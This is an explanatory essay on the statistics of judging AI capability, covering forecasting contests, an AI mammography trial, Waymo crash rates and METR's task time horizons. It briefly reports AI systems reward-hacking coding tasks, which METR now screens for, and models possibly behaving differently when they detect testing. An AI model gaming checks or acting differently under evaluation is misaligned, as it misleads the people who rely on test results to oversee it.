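A non-inferiority test can show that an AI system's success rate is not lower than people's by more than a stated margin, though no finite test can show that the two rates are exactly equal. Researchers fix the margin before they collect any results. They then assume that the AI system is worse by at least that much, and reject the assumption only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. With too little data, they usually can't reject it, so the claim of parity remains unsupported.

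Let h be people's true success rate, a the AI system's and δ the margin. The number of independent tasks needed in each group is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [h(1 − h) + a(1 − a)] / (δ − h + a)².

The 1.645 means that a system that falls short by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 means that a system with success rate *a* has an 80% chance of passing, which is called the power of the test. If both rates are 90% and the margin is 5 points, *n* is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 445 tasks per group.

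| People's success rate | AI system's success rate | Margin | Tasks per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5 points | 445 |
| 90% | 90% | 2 points | 2,780 |
| 90% | 88% | 5 points | 1,340 |
| 90% | 92% | 5 points | 210 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 points | 1,240 |

Few tests of difficult work are this large. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. If an AI system and a second freelancer each succeeded on about half of them, 240 projects would be enough for a margin of about 11 points by the same formula, but not 5. Giving both the same tasks reduces the number needed if they tend to fail at the same ones. If each succeeded on 90% of tasks and their failures were unrelated, exactly one of them would succeed on 18% of tasks. If their failures overlapped enough to lower that to 10%, about 250 shared tasks would be enough for a 5-point margin.

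The margin needs a justification. A margin of five percentage points would allow a 10% failure rate to rise by half, to 15%, and a 1% failure rate to rise sixfold, to 6%. A sensible margin depends on how serious the extra failures would be. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the system passes.

### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of its best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals led ten bots by a negligible 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, for example 61%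 instead of 50%.

The true difference could still be larger. In four earlier comparisons, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the 95% confidence intervals extended roughly 9 to 11 points on either side of the result. If the summer interval was about as wide, the data were compatible with a lead of around 9 points for either team.

One of those earlier comparisons shows why it is risky to read a nonsignificant difference as parity. In the last quarter of 2024 the professionals led by 8.9 points, but the interval ran from a 1-point lead for the bots to an 18.8-point lead for the professionals, so the difference wasn't significant. In the next two quarters the professionals had significant leads of 17.7 and 20 points.

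A non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points would need nearly five times as many questions as the comparison from the second quarter of 2025, assuming scores varied as much between questions. There are plenty of questions for bots, and Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in spring 2026. But professionals have limited time and answer only some of the questions.

The gap was also close to zero in spring 2026, which makes near-parity more likely than a single tie would. The evidence that the bots have improved is even stronger, because luck is unlikely to explain a fall in the gap from 20 points to almost zero within a year. These results compare teams, so they don't show that any single bot matches a single professional.

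Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus contest of about fifty questions in which people took the first two places and an AI system came third. It notes that luck plays a large part in such contests and concludes that people and AI are in a "statistical dead heat". The role of luck makes it uncertain who is better, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that they are equally good.

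ForecastBench is a larger test, but its result is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment disputes this in *Not So Fast*, reporting that AI models have not equalled its superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells those superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.

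Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench beat the market prices they receive with some of the questions. The benchmark had evaluated 527 forecasters by August 2026. If none were better than the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. After correcting for this, Dominus found that none beat the price. But the correction requires such strong evidence that a forecaster slightly better than the market could easily fall short, so this result doesn't show that none is better.

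### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening used a non-inferiority test. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

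The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. If AI support caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, more of these cancers should appear. The trial would succeed if it ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's, the margin the organisers had set.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its margin, and would have missed a margin of 15%. It didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

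The interval is wide because the 106,000 women had only 175 interval cancers. For rare outcomes, the precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of people without one.

Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have done no harm for years, or ever, so the higher percentage is weaker evidence of a health benefit than it looks. The evidence that AI support saves work is clearer, as ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

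At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and people decided whom to call back for more tests. The results are good evidence that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work. They don't show what would happen if AI replaced the first radiologist too, because nobody in the trial was screened by AI alone.

### When failures are rare

In some jobs the failures that matter most are so rare that testers may not see any. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

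(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. With one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

By the same arithmetic, testers don't need millions of miles to reject a very bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A system with that crash rate has only about a 5% chance of driving a thousand miles without a crash.

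The rule of three fails if the trials depend on each other. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions give 300 answers, but if a system always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 10% rather than 1%.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. An update can introduce a new kind of failure, so strictly the count restarts with each version. Developers may have good reasons to think that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, but those reasons come from engineering, not from the rule.

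Finally, the trials have to resemble the conditions of use. A thousand runs without a failure in dry weather put an upper bound on the failure rate in dry weather, but not in snow.

### How many miles for a driverless car?

Road deaths are rare enough to make this a serious problem. In the United States, 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013 while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. If there were no deaths, the cars would need to travel 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

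| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below people's, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

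Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. If the cars really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, and regulators only wanted to know that they caused at most 10% more, the formula behind the table's last row gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, which is still far more than any test fleet could drive.

A much safer car needs fewer miles, but still more than 275 million. If cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have only a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. They would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles.

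Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test-driving before release. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, collected most of its evidence after release, by carrying paying passengers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
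|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash that set off an airbag in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault. Waymo's researchers had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Driving 38 times as far has barely changed that estimate, so the early result wasn't due to luck.

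### The human benchmark

The comparison depends on accurate figures for human drivers. Waymo takes these from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The resulting benchmark varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

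People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal government. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This adjustment is uncertain because the estimate is national and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

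A less obvious mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a Waymo car that hits a human-driven car adds one to Waymo's total. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the first figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

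Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, dealt with underreporting in another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged 22% of the crashes certainly or possibly serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%).

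These judgements are subjective, and the mileage data still comes from Waymo. But the method doesn't need an estimate of how many crashes go unreported, and it leads to the same conclusion. It is hard to see how errors in both benchmarks could make a fleet look safer than average if it weren't.

About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. This explains part of the difference in injuries, but not the difference in airbag deployments, because airbags go off in empty cars too.

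### What the miles have settled

Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on city streets in the places where they have driven most. There is also enough data to draw conclusions about some types of crash. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anything from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. With five times the mileage, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human benchmark rate. The difference is smaller for rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169), and it isn't statistically significant for head-on crashes that set off an airbag (9 against 13).

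It is still unsettled whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so the study's finding of none was weak evidence. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six, if the same rate applies to the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death. Even if all three were fatal, drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

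Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it has too few miles to find a significant difference. Each new death can noticeably change the comparison, even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that another vehicle hit a pedestrian in August 2026, after the period these figures cover, and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo car.

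The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is difficult to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It is easier to compare Waymo with people who drive newer cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, so the age of other people's cars explains little of its advantage.

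Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small, and none of its main cities gets much snow. It also combines all software versions. Most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, but the comparison doesn't give a separate crash rate for the current version.

In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 19 times, and in December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. One flaw had affected a whole fleet, so its cars were not independent trials in the way that thousands of separate human drivers nearly are. Austin's schools reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, after the recall.

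According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, the car in the 12 January incident resumed its journey after a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. It then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody crashed, so the incident doesn't appear in any of the crash rates above. It also shows that Waymo's record, like the one in the Swedish trial, is that of a system that includes people, because remote staff help the cars in unusual situations.

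Waymo's record is no evidence about its competitors. Other companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver, so it is impossible to know how often they crash per mile (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

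## What happens when AI systems outgrow the tests?

A driverless car can always drive more miles, but a benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and can become saturated, with AI systems scoring too close to the maximum to show further progress. Researchers can write a harder test, but they can't directly compare 80% on the new test with 80% on the old one. The testing group METR tried to get around this by measuring how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a human. This scale has no upper limit in principle, but in practice METR can't measure beyond the longest tasks it has.

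### From human hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

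The researchers timed skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

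p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and h and β are chosen to best match the system's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steep the curve is. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a system succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at 15-minute tasks, 5 of 10 at one-hour tasks and 2 of 10 at four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly. At 15 minutes, t/h is 1/4 and p is 1/1.25, or 80%. At four hours, t/h is 4 and p is 1/5, or 20%. The system's 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

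In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at about the same rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

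### Running out of long tasks

Saturation makes the time horizon unreliable well before a system solves every task in a test. If the longest tasks take four hours and β is again 1, a system that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at them has a 50% horizon of 16 hours according to the formula. With 9 successes its horizon is 36 hours, and with 10 it is infinite. These estimates are extrapolations, because the test contains no tasks longer than four hours.

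METR ran into this problem in February 2026, when it estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had just expanded its test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). No task in the test was longer than 30 hours, so the upper half of the interval was outside the test's range.

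In a research note the following month, METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is plausible |

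In the third row, a better record on easy tasks shortens the 50% horizon, which is counterintuitive but follows from the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve makes failure on very short tasks almost impossible, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles while the 50% horizon falls. METR (2026) had acknowledged in an earlier note that better results on hard tasks can similarly lower the 80% horizon, because a curve with only two adjustable parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately.

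The drop to about seven hours comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems that Opus 4.6 solved far more often than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter at the top of the scale.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times will tend to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

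### A forecast that may outlast its test

Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the leading model's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The leading model's horizon was about five hours on 14 January, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about five weeks later.

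Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. The 12-hour horizon had not exceeded even the low end of the January range, but ten months remained, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra also doubted that METR could create enough new tasks to measure the horizon through the end of the year. Without those tasks, nobody could have confirmed the forecast even if it had come true.

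Longer tasks take more human work to calibrate. Timing four people on each of 20 month-long tasks, at 160 hours per attempt, would take 12,800 hours, five times the total in the 2025 paper. Many attempts would fail. In that paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on all but the very short tasks.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and METR (2026) reported that these tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, because the tasks alone could no longer support it.

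Adding more long tasks to the tests might not be enough, because the meaning of "long" becomes unclear. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Cotra suspects that many months-long software projects similarly consist mostly of pieces that each take a few weeks. If so, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team rather than one person.

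### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tests public models on skills that matter for AI research, using a new collection that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. No model met the required standard on separate tasks that call for judgement.

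A working week is about 40 hours, the upper end of Cotra's January range, so the January forecast was too low but not absurd. The later guess of over 100 hours could prove too high, since going from 40 to 100 hours takes nearly five months at this rate. However, newer models may already be ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Neither comparison is exact, because METR changed the tasks in between.

Doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.4-fold for the 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2024, the enlarged collection gave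 a doubling time of 89 days, or just under three months. The November figure is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up during 2026.

### How sound is the trend?

Two outside groups reanalysed METR's data in the autumn of 2026. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems, which was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Their models also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

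Task difficulty rises little between three and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Some of the apparent progress between them may therefore reflect this flat stretch more than a large gain in ability. The flat stretch can't explain growth since then, because difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

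METR's method treats the times humans took to complete the tasks as exact. The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

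If METR's estimates of task length are all wrong by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. For example, if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every system's horizon doubles too, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler identifies a possible error of this kind that outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical participant, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart suggests.

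METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. This makes tasks look easier than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. Accounting for these failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own correction for noise lowers the horizons of the strongest systems by perhaps 30%, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth models to the data. All four matched the past equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Anyone who extends the steady past trend to a one-month or one-year horizon is therefore assuming a growth model that the data don't favor over the others.

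### When the answer key is wrong

Tests can also fail because some official answers are wrong, and these errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the official answers are wrong, independently of the system's own mistakes. A system that is right 95% of the time will score about 90%, and around half of its answers marked wrong will be correct. If it is right 99% of the time, it will score about 94%, and five in six of its answers marked wrong will be correct. A perfect system would score 95%. Something similar had happened on ImageNet by 2022, when nearly half of the answers the best models were still marked down for were correct.

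If researchers recheck only the answers marked wrong, the score can only rise, because they never catch wrong answers that match errors in the answer key. To avoid this bias, they would also have to recheck a sample of the answers marked right. They need someone who can tell which answer is correct, and when the problems are at the edge of an expert's ability, such people are scarce and may themselves rely on AI.

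Coding tasks have this problem too, because the programs that mark them can contain errors. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring mistakes, or tasks that a system could easily "reward-hack", meaning pass without doing the work. METR now searches each system's attempts for such tricks, and several people review the suspicious attempts before it publishes a horizon. This is slow, and a complete evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

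### Real work inside the companies

Even with all these corrections, the tasks may not resemble the work people want done. OpenAI and Google now publish some data on what happens when their own staff give work to AI agents, and the results look much less impressive than the benchmark horizons.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, examined where its agents' performance was still uneven. The agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both statements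 can be true, since an agent may complete some tasks that take people days while failing at more than half of those that take a few hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly mislead people about real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate for the same models was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam's other ratios imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By the same comparison, the forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known account of very fast progress, was more than 110 times too high.

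The benchmark half of the comparison is extrapolated from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, by converting that score into a METR horizon. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, roughly twice what METR had measured for Mythos months earlier. That is believable given how fast horizons were growing, although critics told Naam that the index might not be the right measure. Even if the estimate were double the true value, the gap would still be about 16-fold.

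Another reply was that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. Such a lead could affect Naam's largest ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the companies' data with an estimate for the frontier of AI as a whole. It would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare estimates for the same models.

A better explanation for much of the gap is that the two sides measure human time differently. The people METR timed had never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than from the maintainers' times. If OpenAI's researchers judge a task by how long it would take them, a "12-minute" task at OpenAI could be one to four hours long on METR's scale.

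Critics also suggested that some of the tasks might be impossible. Test-makers try to remove such tasks, but employees can easily ask for something that can't be done. Suppose the imaginary system with a 50% horizon of one hour receives requests of which 15% are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 15 minutes to just under 4, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 42 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate.

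Combined with the difference between contractors and maintainers, this would produce a gap of 20- to 72-fold, which easily covers Naam's ratios. But the 15% is only an illustration, and the contractor comparison used a small set of jobs, so other factors may also be involved. METR also accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work, and has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program score it. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a person would have succeeded with the same requests.

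These explanations don't make the internal figures wrong. A manager deciding what to delegate needs to know how often agents finish the jobs staff give them, including the vague and impossible ones. For that purpose, Naam's data is more useful than METR's chart.

For a forecaster, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the doubling time is 3.6 months and the gap stays at 33-fold, agents will be able to do at work in about 18 months what they can do on benchmarks today. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continued for years, the benchmark trend would be a very poor guide to when AI could take over real projects.

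At METR's rate, though, a horizon would grow only about 2.2-fold in four months, and changes in what people delegate could hide that increase. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If the two-hour tasks of October were messier than those of June, agents could have improved a great deal without finishing many more of them. OpenAI could test this by keeping a sample of real requests from June and giving them to each new model.

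### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic has released less of this kind of data, and Naam calls on it to match OpenAI. But it let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had used its right to remove non-public information.

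Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure.

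Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerned scores on well-specified tasks, where progress can be much faster than on the rest of a job, as the dispute over real work shows.

The acceleration is also easier to see from inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a chart of only Anthropic's public models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks that reading is untenable once the unreleased models are added. Outsiders can't test those models, so they have to rely on the scores Anthropic shared with METR.

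METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves.

The public evidence, with estimates as low as 1.1, is compatible with very little acceleration. Anyone more confident of acceleration than this evidence warrants is relying on METR's judgement of what Anthropic withheld. That judgement is more trustworthy because METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and published its high-level conclusions freely. But no other group can repeat the analysis. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations,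 and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant even after seeing it.

The uncertainty has practical consequences because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted report, which would let a few more people, but not the public, check METR's reasoning.

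## Can anyone show that a system lacks a capability?

A rule-out claim is a claim that a system lacks a certain capability. Companies make such claims to justify releasing a model, for instance by arguing that it couldn't help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic relies partly on them when it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Forecasters make them whenever they write that AI "still can't" do something.

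One sound demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something. Deep Blue's match victory over Kasparov showed that a computer could beat him, even though it had lost to him the year before. Failures are harder to interpret because the system may lack the capability, the testers may have elicited it badly, or safeguards may have made the system refuse. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of developers' reports often can't tell which of these explains a low score. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

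This asymmetry applies only to claims that a system can do something at all. A few failures can refute a claim that a system does something reliably, while supporting that claim takes a long run of successes.

Repeated failures put an upper bound on the success rate. By the formula behind the rule of three, ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, five attempts would produce at least one success 78% of the time. The bound also applies only to the prompts, tools and budget that the testers used. If the harness was poor, more attempts would measure performance in that harness more precisely, but would not show how the model performs in a better one.

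### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for the people who completed that level.

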